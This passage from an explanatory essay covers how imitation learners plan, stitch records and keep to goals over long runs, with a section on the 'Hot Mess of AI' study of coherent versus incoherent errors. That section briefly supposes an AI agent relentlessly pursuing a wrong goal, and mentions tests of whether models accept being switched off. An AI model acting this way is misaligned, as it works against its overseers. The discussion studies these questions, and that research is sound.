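Models can also write their plans down in a *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes during such reasoning and found that models planned only a short way ahead. A model that can read its earlier steps has less need to hold a long plan in its activations.

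### How far ahead do people plan?

None of these results shows a language model planning further ahead than the people who wrote its training text. The rhyme experiments cover one line of verse, and the sorting example covers eight tokens of code. A person can choose a rhyme before starting a line, and a novelist can decide who committed the murder before writing the first chapter.

A more exact comparison would require measurements of people, and the model studies offer few. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people anticipate language "words and sometimes sentences ahead", but this research is partly about predicting what one is about to hear rather than planning what to say. Maar and colleagues cite evidence that speakers plan their words in advance, but don't say how far. Neither study tested people on the tasks it gave to models.

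Researchers could start with the missing-word test, removing the last words from second lines written by people and by a base model, then having a separate model fill them in. If the separate model predicted the original rhymes better for the base model's lines, the base model would be preparing its rhymes more consistently than people do. This would show a longer planning horizon only if the difference was already present early in the line.

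The tests of hidden planning in open models also covered only models with up to 70 billion parameters. Most of these studies found more planning in larger models, so the strongest current models may plan more than the ones tested.

Because authors revise, a language model that imitates their writing could have a reason to look further ahead than they did. A novelist who decides on the murderer in chapter twenty can go back and plant a clue in chapter two. A poet can write "rabbit" at the end of a line first and then fill in the words before it. The model has to predict the finished text from beginning to end, without being able to go back. To predict the clue in chapter two well, it would need to anticipate an ending that the novelist hadn't yet thought of when first writing that chapter.

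## Can recorded trial and error, or a request for better results, carry an imitator past its data?

A revised text can be better than anything its author could have written in one pass. Other features of the training data might also take an imitator beyond its demonstrators' usual level. If Vera's games come with their results, someone can ask her copy for a winning game instead of a typical one. If the records show her getting better over the years, the copy might learn how she improves as well as how she plays.

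### Asking for a win

Conditioning means giving an imitator extra information about each record, such as its outcome, its goal or its author's skill. This information is true during training, but the user chooses it when running the trained imitator. *Offline RL made easier* (Emmons, Eysenbach and Levine, 2022) lists goal states, future rewards and verbal descriptions of the task among the things researchers have conditioned on.

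Researchers call the version that uses outcomes return-conditioned supervised learning, a return being the total reward that a record earns. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give its loss as

$$\hat L(\pi) = -\sum_{\tau \in D}\sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g(\tau))$$

where D is the set of records τ, a_t and s_t are the action and the state at step t, and g(τ) is the record's return. This is the cloning loss with one more input. Reward appears only as a label, and training doesn't strengthen an action for earning it. With unlimited data, the best copy for a requested return g follows Bayes' rule:

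$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

Here β is the demonstrator's own policy. The fraction compares how often the requested return follows this action with how often it occurs overall.

Vera captured the knight in 78% of the games she won, so if we ask her copy for a win, it captures 78% of the time. If the rest of the game goes as usual, the copy wins 55.6% of the time, compared with Vera's 54%. Always capturing would win 60%. The copy falls short of that because it plays as Vera did in all the games she won, including some she was lucky to win after retreating.

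Requesting the best outcome can backfire when outcomes depend on luck. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers added, a safe action always yields 0.9, while a lottery yields 1 in 10% of plays and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator chooses each half the time. Every record with a return of 1 comes from a lottery win, so an imitator asked for 1 plays the lottery every time and averages 0.1. If asked for 0.9, it always chooses the safe action.

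Sometimes no request will make the copy take the best action every time. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, and the demonstrator takes the better one only one time in ten. Each action then accounts for half of the demonstrator's successes, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1. If we request success, the copy takes each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. That is better than the demonstrator's 18%, but worse than the 90% it would get by always taking the better action.

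Where chance plays no part, a copy can deliver exactly the return that the user requests. Some record from the same starting point must have earned that return, and the request has to shrink as the copy collects rewards. Brandfonbrener and colleagues get this result from a more general bound. If α is the share of records that earned the requested return, ε the chance of a surprise at each step and H the number of steps, the copy's average shortfall is at most

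$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

Suppose a task has 20 steps worth up to 1 point each, one record in ten earned the requested return, and surprises happen once in 10,000 steps. The shortfall is then at most 0.48 points. So a copy can outperform its average demonstrator by a wide margin, but the method gives it no way to improve on the best record.

The imitator may not even match the best recorded performance, because a careless demonstrator rarely makes a long run of good choices. In another of their examples, the imitator learns to prefer the right first move only from returns that appear in about one in 10^(H/2) records, where H is the number of steps in the task. For a 20-step task, that is one record in ten billion.

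They found the same problem in an experiment with a simulated point that wandered across a plane. A goal region gave a reward of 1, and a larger ring around it gave a penalty of 1. Runs that reached the goal had usually lost more in the ring than they gained at the goal, so the data contained few if any positive returns, and the return-conditioned imitators never learned to achieve one. The imitators did well when the reward instead rose smoothly toward the goal.

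Requesting a higher return than any in the data doesn't help. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance rises with the requested return up to about the best return in the data, then drops sharply. A request can also exceed what the network has learned to do. Without search, for example, Allie played well below the level of the 2500-rated players it was asked to imitate.

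### A chess network's estimate of skill

A network can condition on skill without a label if it infers the player's strength from the moves. Adam Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found such an estimate in transformers trained on the written moves of Lichess games. The transformers learned by imitation alone, predicting the next character without seeing any ratings. A linear probe on their activations could classify the players in a game as weak or strong. Estimating skill helps with prediction because beginners and experts often play different moves in the same position.

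Karvonen then subtracted the average activations for weak players from those for strong players, and added the difference to a network's activations while it played against a weak setting of Stockfish. In games that started with 20 random moves, this raised the network's win rate from about 17% to about 43%. The gain was much smaller in ordinary games.

Random opening moves look like a beginner's, so a faithful imitator should predict more bad moves. The intervention seems to have stopped the network from predicting them and let it use chess ability it already had. Someone who tests an imitator only in its default state may therefore underestimate what it has learned. But the added direction runs from weak players to strong ones, and the data included both. The result doesn't show that the network can play better than the strongest players it learned from, or look further ahead.

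### From A to B to C

Suppose Vera's records show her walking from A to B, Boris's show him walking from B to C, and the learner has to walk from A to C. Researchers call joining parts of different records *stitching*.

Goal-conditioned cloning labels each recorded step with a place the same walker reached later. Vera's step out of A gets the label B, and Boris's step out of B gets the label C, but no step out of A gets the label C. So when the network is at A and the goal is C, the loss is the same whether it steps toward B or in the opposite direction.

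*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) describes this as a problem of combinatorial generalization. The learner has seen the starting point and the goal, but never together. The paper argues that we shouldn't expect more data of the same kind or bigger networks to solve the problem, and supervised methods failed at it in the paper's experiments.

Many reinforcement-learning methods can stitch because they use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the goal. They first learn that B leads to C, and then that a step toward B is also a step toward C. An imitator trained on whole records never makes this inference.

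The same difficulty arises with returns. Suppose Vera and Boris both walk from A through B to C. Vera collects 6 points before B and 2 after it, while Boris collects 1 before B and 5 after it. Vera's total of 8 is the highest on record, so a request for 8 makes the copy follow her all the way. Taking her first half and his second half would earn 11.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, propose changing the request at each point to the highest return that any record earned from there onward. At A this is 8, so the copy starts on Vera's route and collects 6. At B it is 5, so the copy switches to Boris's route and finishes with 11. They prove that the copy always does at least as well with this rule as with ordinary return conditioning.

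This rule can still miss the best combination. If Vera collects 8 and then nothing, and Boris collects 1 and then 9, the highest recorded return from A is Boris's 10. The copy starts on his route and finishes with 10, although collecting Vera's 8 and then Boris's 9 would have given 17. Liu and colleagues prove that a version of the rule that takes more steps into account can find the best policy that the data support. In effect, the planning then happens when the request is calculated, and the copy only has to carry out short stretches it has seen before.

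### Adding the missing goals

Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, make up the labels that ordinary cloning lacks. They first train a model to generate places where a walker might end up later. If M(· | s, a) is the distribution of these places after action a in state s, it satisfies

$$M(\cdot \mid s, a) = (1-\gamma)\,P(\cdot \mid s, a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[M(\cdot \mid s', a')\right]$$

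where P gives the next state, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ sets how far into the future the model reaches. The prediction at A builds on the prediction at B. Since Boris's records show that B leads to C, the model learns that a walker at A might end up at C, even though nobody made that trip. Lawson and colleagues can then label Vera's first step with the goal C and use ordinary cloning.

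In four simulated mazes, this raised the average success rate of goal-conditioned cloning from 31% to 79%, and in the largest maze from 0% to 54%. When the generated goals came from a model that had learned only from later points in the same record, the average was 37%, so almost all of the gain came from joining records. On robot-arm tasks that required combining several short skills, success rose from 13% to 52%.

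The policy learns only by imitation, but the labels come from temporal-difference learning, a central technique of reinforcement learning. Lawson and colleagues prove that with perfect generated goals, their method is equivalent to one step of policy improvement. The copy favors actions that would make the goal more likely if the demonstrators' usual mix of behavior followed them. Asking Vera's copy for a win reweighted actions in the same way, except that the estimated futures now extend across records.

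### Planning with short pieces

CompDiffuser, a planner introduced in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (Luo, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), instead joins the pieces when it acts. It uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the result resembles the training data. The model learned by imitating trips through mazes, without reward. In the main datasets, no trip covered more than four blocks, while the test routes were up to 30 blocks long.

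To make a longer plan, the program generates several short, overlapping stretches of route at once. Each time the model removes some noise from a stretch, it uses the neighboring stretches as input. The first stretch must begin at the starting point and the last must end at the goal, so information from both ends spreads through the plan. The table shows how often a simulated four-legged robot or humanoid then reached the goal.

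| Maze | Four-legged robot, plain cloning | Four-legged robot, CompDiffuser | Humanoid, plain cloning | Humanoid, CompDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 45% | 96% | 29% | 91% |
| Large | 3% | 86% | 6% | 72% |
| Giant | 0% | 65% | 0% | 67% |

CompDiffuser has several parts that plain cloning lacks. Its plans for these robots are lists of positions, so a second network turns them into movements. Someone also has to choose how many stretches to join, and in one giant maze nine or ten worked best. If the robot strays too far from the plan, the program makes a new one. Without replanning, the four-legged robot succeeded in the giant maze only 27% of the time.

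In *Beyond Mimicry*, a position paper without experiments, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026) argue that today's imitation learners are essentially memorizers that can't recombine what they have learned. Plain cloning's results in the giant mazes fit this description. But once the program could combine the same short trips, it succeeded in most attempts, so the demonstrations contained the necessary information.

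### Copying a program as it learns

Each record so far has shown behavior at one level of skill. In 2022, Laskin and colleagues instead recorded reinforcement-learning programs, which are trained with rewards, from their first clumsy attempts at a task to their later successes. They then trained a transformer by imitation alone, having it predict a program's next action from a long stretch of that program's history. They called this method algorithm distillation.

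Predicting the next action requires working out what the program has learned so far. On a new task, the transformer starts with no history and does badly, then improves as its own attempts accumulate in its input, even though its parameters never change. Moeini, Wang and colleagues call this ability in-context reinforcement learning in their 2025 paper, *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They report that Laskin's transformer could learn new bandit problems, in which a player chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. It did nearly as well as standard algorithms even when the researchers arranged the payouts so that the best choices from training did poorly.

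Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, work out what an ideal imitator of this kind does. Write D_{t−1} for the experience so far, s_t for the present state, D_T for the complete record, M for the task and E for the demonstrator's rule. The imitator then chooses action a with probability

$$\mathbb{E}\left[E(a \mid D_T, M) \mid D_{t-1}, s_t\right]$$

An imitator averages the demonstrator's behavior over whatever the demonstrator may know that the imitator doesn't. In algorithm distillation, the demonstrator is a learning program that knows nothing extra, so the average is just the program's own rule. An exact copy therefore learns no faster than the program did. An imitator might learn faster if the records leave out some attempts, because a program seems to improve ten times as fast when only every tenth attempt is kept.

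### When the demonstrator knows the answer

The formula has a more surprising consequence when the demonstrator has more information than its imitator. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a network called the decision-pretrained transformer to predict the best action in a given state. Its input is the state plus some experience of the task, which may come from random behavior. An optimal policy for the task supplies the labels, so every training example includes the right answer.

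Suppose the left slot machine pays half the time, while the right one pays 80% of the time in half of the training tasks and 20% of the time in the other half. The right machine is the better choice in half of the tasks, so before any pulls the network gives it a probability of 0.5. After one win on the right machine, this rises to 0.8, and after two wins to 0.94. If the first pull loses instead, it falls to 0.2. If we draw actions from these probabilities, the network will try both machines early on and then usually settle on the better one.

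The demonstrator always had information about which machine was better, so it never explored. The network has to predict the demonstrator's choices without that information, which leads it to explore. Lee and colleagues prove that an ideal version of their network performs *posterior sampling*, which means it draws a possible task at random, weighted by each task's probability given the experience so far, then acts optimally for that task. In experiments with five slot machines, the real network matched hand-designed exploration algorithms.

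The network could also outperform the program that supplied its experience. In one experiment, payouts depended on the machines' features through the same formula in every task, apart from a few unknown numbers. The experience came from a version of Thompson sampling, a common form of posterior sampling, that ignored the features. The network did much better than this program and nearly as well as an algorithm that received the features directly. It also has a lower proven limit on the total reward lost over K pulls. With 1,000 machines and 10 features, the limit grows like 10√K for the network and about 32√K for Thompson sampling without the features, leaving out constants and logarithms.

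But the network couldn't outperform the policy that supplied its labels, because the labels were optimal. In another experiment, the labels came from agents that had learned each task by reinforcement learning, and the network did about equally well. Both experiments needed labels from a policy that could already solve the training tasks.

The network could also stitch together parts of different demonstrations when those parts were in its input. Lee and colleagues trained it only on expert demonstrations of two tasks in a dark room, then tested it on a third. Given only demonstrations of the first two tasks as input, it found a path to the third goal.

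### An artificial history of improvement

In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2024) made a fixed demonstrator act completely at random at first, then gradually reduced the randomness. This produced records that look like those of a learner getting better, without requiring learning programs or optimal labels. A transformer then learned to predict the next action in these records, again by imitation alone.

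In some experiments they stopped reducing the noise early, so that even the best behavior in the data was far from optimal. The transformer still learned to do much better on new tasks:

| Task | Best policy in the data | Transformer after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Find a hidden square | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Find a key, then a door | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Find a hidden platform from camera images | 0.52 | 0.92 |

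In the first task, the best policy in the data achieved 40% of the optimal score, but the transformer reached nearly 90%. It did this without being given the goal's location, which the demonstrators in the first two tasks had from the start. In the third task, the demonstrators had learned from reward.

There are two plausible explanations. The remaining mistakes were random by design, so the transformer could have averaged them out, as low-temperature sampling did in chess. Or it could have learned the trend in the records and predicted that behavior would keep improving. The transformer gained most when the noise declined over about 2,000 attempts per goal, and less when the decline was much faster or slower. This suggests that it used the trend, but Zisman and colleagues point out that fast schedules also leave less exploration in the data, so their experiments don't show which explanation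 is right.

The transformer couldn't make up for a missing skill. In one version of the key-and-door task, the demonstrators were noisier and rarely reached the door. The transformer learned to find the key but had trouble with the door. When the demonstrators were only moderately noisy, the transformer still beat the best policy in its data.

These methods give the learner quite different kinds of help:

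| Method | Experience in the input | What the network predicts | What the demonstrator knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm distillation | A program's attempts so far | The program's next action | Only its own attempts |
| Decision-pretrained transformer | Any experience of the task | The best action | The task itself |
| Noise distillation | Attempts with less and less noise | The next action, noise included | The goal, in the two grid tasks |

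### Imitating a written-out search

Leela's policy network copies the results of a search, but a network can also copy the search itself if a program writes down each step. Gandhi and colleagues tried this in *Stream of Search* (2024) with Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Simple search programs recorded the combinations they tried, including the dead ends and the points where they turned back. A small language model trained from scratch to predict these records solved about half of the new problems, while a model trained only on correct solutions solved about a quarter.

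Here, imitating failures along with successes worked better than imitating only perfect answers. The star-graph results suggest why, since networks trained on perfect paths had to find the right first step all at once. Writing out a search divides that decision into small steps, each of which can be learned from the one before.

Up to this point the model had only imitated search programs. Gandhi and colleagues then trained it further, either on its own successful attempts or with reinforcement learning. These models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the search programs could solve. So the clearest improvement on the demonstrators came after the researchers began selecting attempts by outcome.

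Searchformer (Lehnert and colleagues, 2024) shows the same division. It first learned to imitate A-star, a search method that keeps a list of partial plans and extends whichever seems likely to lead to the shortest complete plan. The network learned to write out which states A-star added to its list and removed from it, followed by the finished plan. The researchers then had it produce many searches for each puzzle, kept short ones that ended in an optimal plan, and trained it on those. After several rounds, it found optimal solutions to 93.7% of new box-pushing puzzles and used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the original A-star program. Although each round used supervised training, the selection favored shorter searches, so imitation of A-star alone can't explain the reduction.

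*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), a later study by Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, found drawbacks to imitating searches. It compared a model that had learned from written-out searches with one that had learned only from solutions but could make several separate attempts. With the same amount of computation, the searching model did worse on Countdown and better on Sudoku. The researchers suggest that fixed examples can lock a model into an inefficient way of searching. Reinforcement learning then helped the searching models considerably, so here too, finding out which searches work gave the models something that copying searches had not.

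### Horizons longer than the records

CompDiffuser plans further ahead than the trips in its training data extend. It chooses its first steps based on a goal up to 30 blocks away, though no recorded trip went further than four. The policy that Lawson and colleagues trained on generated goals can also head for places beyond the end of any record, though it doesn't plan a route before it acts. In both cases, the researchers supplied the operation that connects short stretches, and ordinary cloning on the same data mostly failed in the larger mazes. The four-block limit also came from how people built the dataset, so a learner that exceeds it doesn't necessarily have more foresight than whatever produced the records.

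A model that writes out its searches also plans, since it picks a move after working through what would follow. After imitation alone, however, it follows the same procedure as the search program it learned from. On a harder puzzle, it could run that procedure for longer and produce longer plans than any in its training data, much as someone who learned long division on small numbers can divide large ones. The search program could do the same, so the model wouldn't have more foresight than its demonstrator. The decision-pretrained transformer, by contrast, explores even though no demonstrator did. But posterior sampling doesn't choose actions for what they will reveal later, so this exploration isn't evidence of a longer horizon either.

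An imitator trained on records of improvement might continue the improvement itself. Suppose the records show a player looking one move ahead as a beginner, then two and finally three. An imitator that continued the trend would look four moves ahead. The noise experiments give some reason to think that a learner can continue a trend past the end of its records, but those demonstrators differed only in how often they acted at random, not in how far ahead they looked. Researchers could test this by recording a chess engine at search depths of one, two and then three, and giving the imitator positions in which the right move pays off only at a depth of four. Voting among the recorded engines wouldn't explain success, because none of them searched deeply enough to find the payoff.

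## Does an imitator hold to its goal over long runs?

Even an imitator that had learned to plan far ahead could fail to carry out its plans. During training, it predicts each action in a situation that its demonstrator reached. In a rollout, it acts in situations that result from its own earlier actions, so one mistake can lead to another. If it made mistakes independently on 1% of steps, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, the chance would be about 0.004%.

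But a run with a few mistakes can still reach its goal. How much the mistakes matter depends on whether the imitator can recover from them.

### Getting lost after one mistake

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied how badly an imitator can do if it can't recover from its mistakes. In one test, a program learned a kart-racing game from a human player. Suppose such a program lets its kart drift to the edge of the track. A good player seldom drives there, so the program has few examples of how to get back and is likely to steer badly again. Ross and Bagnell derived an upper limit on the resulting loss, and this limit grows with the square of the number of steps.

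*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square with a short calculation. Suppose a run has H steps worth up to 1 point each, and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. The imitator errs with probability ε at each step, and after its first error it earns nothing more. Its average loss is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \le \varepsilon H^2$$

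where ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) is the probability that the first error comes at step t, and H − t + 1 is the number of points still available. With an error rate of 0.1%, the imitator loses 4.9 points in a run of 100 steps and 18.8 points in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If it recovered immediately from every error, it would lose only 0.1 and 0.2 points.

Ross and Bagnell addressed this by training over several rounds of play, in which the imitator gradually takes over from the demonstrator. Later methods ask the demonstrator what to do in situations that the imitator has reached on its own. These queries help most when mistakes are easy to correct. If a single wrong action loses at most μ points once the demonstrator takes over again, the imitator's loss grows only in proportion to μH.

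Human records may already provide some of this help. Vera blunders and then plays on, so her copy can learn from her games how she plays bad positions. A demonstrator who never blundered would leave no such examples.

### When longer runs cost nothing extra

Foster and colleagues showed that ordinary cloning can often avoid the quadratic growth. The older analysis multiplies the average rate of wrong actions per step by the length of the run and the reward at stake. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the copy departs from its demonstrator anywhere in a run. The cloning loss, summed over a run, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's whole sequence of actions, so minimizing it trains the copy to match whole runs. The copy can lose reward only in runs where it departs from the demonstrator, and it loses at most the total reward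 in each.

For a demonstrator that always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here J is the expected total reward, π\* the demonstrator, π̂ the copy, R the largest possible total reward, |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose from, and n the number of recorded runs. The length of a run doesn't appear in the bound. For example, suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify a policy, the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and we have 100,000 recorded games. With 99% confidence, the copy wins at most 5.6 percentage points less often than its demonstrator, whether a game lasts 40 moves or 400.

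The 1% example kept the error rate per step fixed as the run got longer. In Foster and colleagues' setting, longer recorded runs also provide more evidence about the demonstrator, so the copy's error rate per step can fall. This works only if what the network learns at one step applies at others, as it does when the same network acts throughout. If each step has a separate rule, the copy has more to learn in a longer run. The next table shows how the limit on the copy's loss grows with H, for a fixed number of recorded runs.

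| Reward | One network for all steps | Separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum for the whole run | Does not grow | In proportion to H |
| Up to 1 point at every step | In proportion to H | In proportion to H² |

The loss therefore grows with the square of the run's length in only one of the table's cases. But when the imitator can earn a point at every step and uses one network throughout, it loses a constant fraction of the available reward, however long the run.

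Vera is harder to imitate because she doesn't always play the same move in the same position. For demonstrators like her, the limit on the loss shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many games. The limit still doesn't depend on the length of a game if only the result counts. But if every step earns its own reward, the number of recorded runs needed to keep the total loss below a given level can again grow with H².

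The guarantee also requires that the network can represent the demonstrator exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues studied problems where it can't. In some of them, the best policy available to the learner produces runs that differ only slightly from the demonstrator's, but cloning produces a policy whose runs differ by roughly H times as much (measured by the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions of runs). They prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step can have this problem. Another method avoids it in theory but takes far too much computation. Language models may well be affected, since a network of limited size can't exactly represent the distribution of all the text on the internet.

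Foster and colleagues tested their result on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The demonstrators were trained by reinforcement learning, and the imitators by imitation alone. With reward scaled to make runs of different lengths comparable, the gap between the imitators and their demonstrators didn't grow on longer runs, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. So an imitator can stay close to its demonstrator for a long time. But the theorems only limit how much worse the imitator can be, so they give no reason to expect it to be steadier than its demonstrator.

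### The same error or a different one each time

A copy that falls short might miss its goal in the same way on every attempt or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this difference to ask whether AI systems fail because they consistently pursue a wrong goal or because they pursue no goal consistently. Bias is the distance between the average outcome and the target, and variance is how much the outcomes scatter around their average. Squared bias and variance add up to the total error, and error-incoherence is the share due to variance:

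$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i\right)}$$

where i runs over the questions or tasks. A score of 0 means that every error is systematic, and a score of 1 means that the errors cancel out on average.

In the earlier position where Vera should capture the knight, suppose a player captures it with probability p. If we score each choice by its squared distance from the right answer, the total error is 2(1 − p), the squared bias is 2(1 − p)² and the variance is 2p(1 − p). The variance is therefore a fraction p of the total error.

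| Probability of the right move | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.980 | 0.420 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 (Vera) | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.420 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 (her steadier copy) | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.95 |

The copy is more reliable than Vera and has less variance, but its error-incoherence is higher because its bias has fallen even further. The copy scored six times as high as she did on maximum entropy goal-directedness. Error-incoherence describes only the errors that remain, which may be very few, so a high value doesn't mean that a system behaves erratically overall.

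### Copying an optimizer

One of Hägele and colleagues' experiments used pure imitation. The demonstrator was a simple program that looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables,

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{T}A\,(x-b)$$

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets the shape of the bowl. The bowl curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes the descent harder. At every step, the program moves a distance of 0.005 in the steepest downhill direction.

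They recorded 20,000 descents of 4,096 steps each and trained transformers with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters on them. Each network read the current position as a string of digits and predicted the program's next step, digit by digit. It received neither a reward nor the location of the lowest point. In the test, each network made 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. It always chose the most probable digits, so the variance in final positions comes from the different starting points, not from random sampling.

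Larger networks predicted the program's steps better, and their runs ended closer to the lowest point. But bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Error-incoherence also rose during each run. The smaller networks eventually lost the right path and got stuck, which kept their variance down. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

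The bias figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The starting points lay around the lowest point. If they were spread evenly, even a network that never moved would have almost no bias, because its final positions would average out near the target. The example paths are more convincing. Larger networks followed the program's path for longer, and the largest matched it almost perfectly.

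*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay by RobertM, raises a different objection, that the small networks missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they had some other goal. On this view, their bias is weak evidence about whether a much more capable system would pursue a wrong goal. One commenter on the essay defended the experiment as at least some evidence that networks learn the right target before they become good optimizers, but left open how strong that evidence is.

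The copies were less consistent than the program they imitated, though the largest came close. But they had little chance to be more consistent, because the program made no random errors for them to leave out. The chess networks that outplayed their data learned from much less consistent players, and low-temperature sampling removed some of those players' scattered mistakes. The experiment also doesn't show that the copies search for the lowest point internally. Hägele and colleagues compare the setup to training a mesa-optimizer, but a network could predict each step without representing the lowest point as a goal.

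### Longer reasoning and harder questions

The same paper measured error-incoherence in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. These models reason at length before answering, an ability their developers strengthened with reinforcement learning. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times.

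On all these tasks, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, however, improved its accuracy and usually made its errors slightly less incoherent.

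Model size had a less consistent effect. Among the Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and somewhat more scattered on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't go back and try again.

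More mistakes don't automatically raise the share of variance. In the example with Vera, the share falls as mistakes become more common. We can therefore learn something about these models' errors from the effect of difficulty, although one commenter on RobertM's essay thought the effect was obvious because everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a long argument can make more of the answers look plausible than a short one can. Long attempts at these questions would then produce a wider range of answers whichever model was reasoning. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule out this explanation.

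RobertM's main complaint is about the word "incoherence". A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has so little error that it would pursue its goal extremely well, even though nearly all of that error is variance. A member of the research team replied that such a system would still be preferable, because when it did pursue a wrong goal, it would be less likely to pursue the same one every time. The team agreed that the word had caused confusion, and reworded their summary of the results to make clear that total error falls as models grow, while the mix of bias and variance in it changes.

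The reply is reasonable about errors across separate runs, but it doesn't settle what happens within one run. Suppose an agent chooses a wrong goal at random at the start of each run and then pursues it relentlessly to the end. Its errors would look highly incoherent across runs, even though each run was dangerously coherent. Another member of the team acknowledged that consistency within a transcript is a separate property, which they hadn't studied.

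Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence that applies directly to imitators. They argue that a language model before reinforcement learning is a dynamical system but not an optimizer, and that optimizers of a fixed goal are extremely rare among all possible dynamical systems. RobertM objects that systems that write grammatical English are equally rare, yet training produces them. A team member accepted the comparison and replied that developers have to work hard for almost every useful property. It remains unclear how much imitation contributes to coherence, since training on records of people pursuing goals also makes a network behave as if it had those goals. The experiments on frontier models can't settle this because those models all had reward training. The paper includes base models only in a comparison of accuracy.

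### Using less than one's full ability

RobertM's objection about ability suggests a fairer test of goal pursuit, which is to compare what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it tried its best. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness this way:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{r_{\text{agent}} - r_{\text{random}}}{r_{\text{full}} - r_{\text{random}}}$$

Here r_agent is the agent's average reward, r_random is the average reward for acting at random, and r_full is the highest average reward any policy with the agent's level of ability could earn. A score of 1 means the agent uses its abilities fully, even if it does badly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

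One study tested models in Blocksworld, a simulated world of blocks that an agent can measure, pick up and stack. The simplest task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of three, four or five blocks. Each measurement of a block has a typical error of 10%, so a careful agent measures every block several times. To find out how well a model can measure, the researchers gave it a separate task of only estimating one block's height. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it always chose blocks with that accuracy.

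Suppose random towers average 15 centimeters, a model's towers average 16.5, and its measuring skill would allow an average of 17.5. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17.5 − 15) = 0.6. A second model whose towers also average 16.5 would score 1 if its measuring skill allowed no more than that.

The other tasks were harder:

- *Cognitive effort:* divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible.
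- *Plan and execute:* also build the towers, while one action in five is replaced by a random one and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes interrupts.
- *Combined task:* do all this without knowing the heights in advance.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight chat models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, all of which had further training after pretraining. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Both came close to full goal-directedness at planning and building, but seemed to fall somewhat short at measuring blocks. Most other models used a smaller share of their ability. The ranking was similar across tasks, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not make it fully goal-directed.

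The most common failing was measuring too little. Every model measured each block less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. GPT-4o's building skills were nearly perfect when tested alone, but it did no better than other models at the larger building task, so its goal-directedness score was lower.

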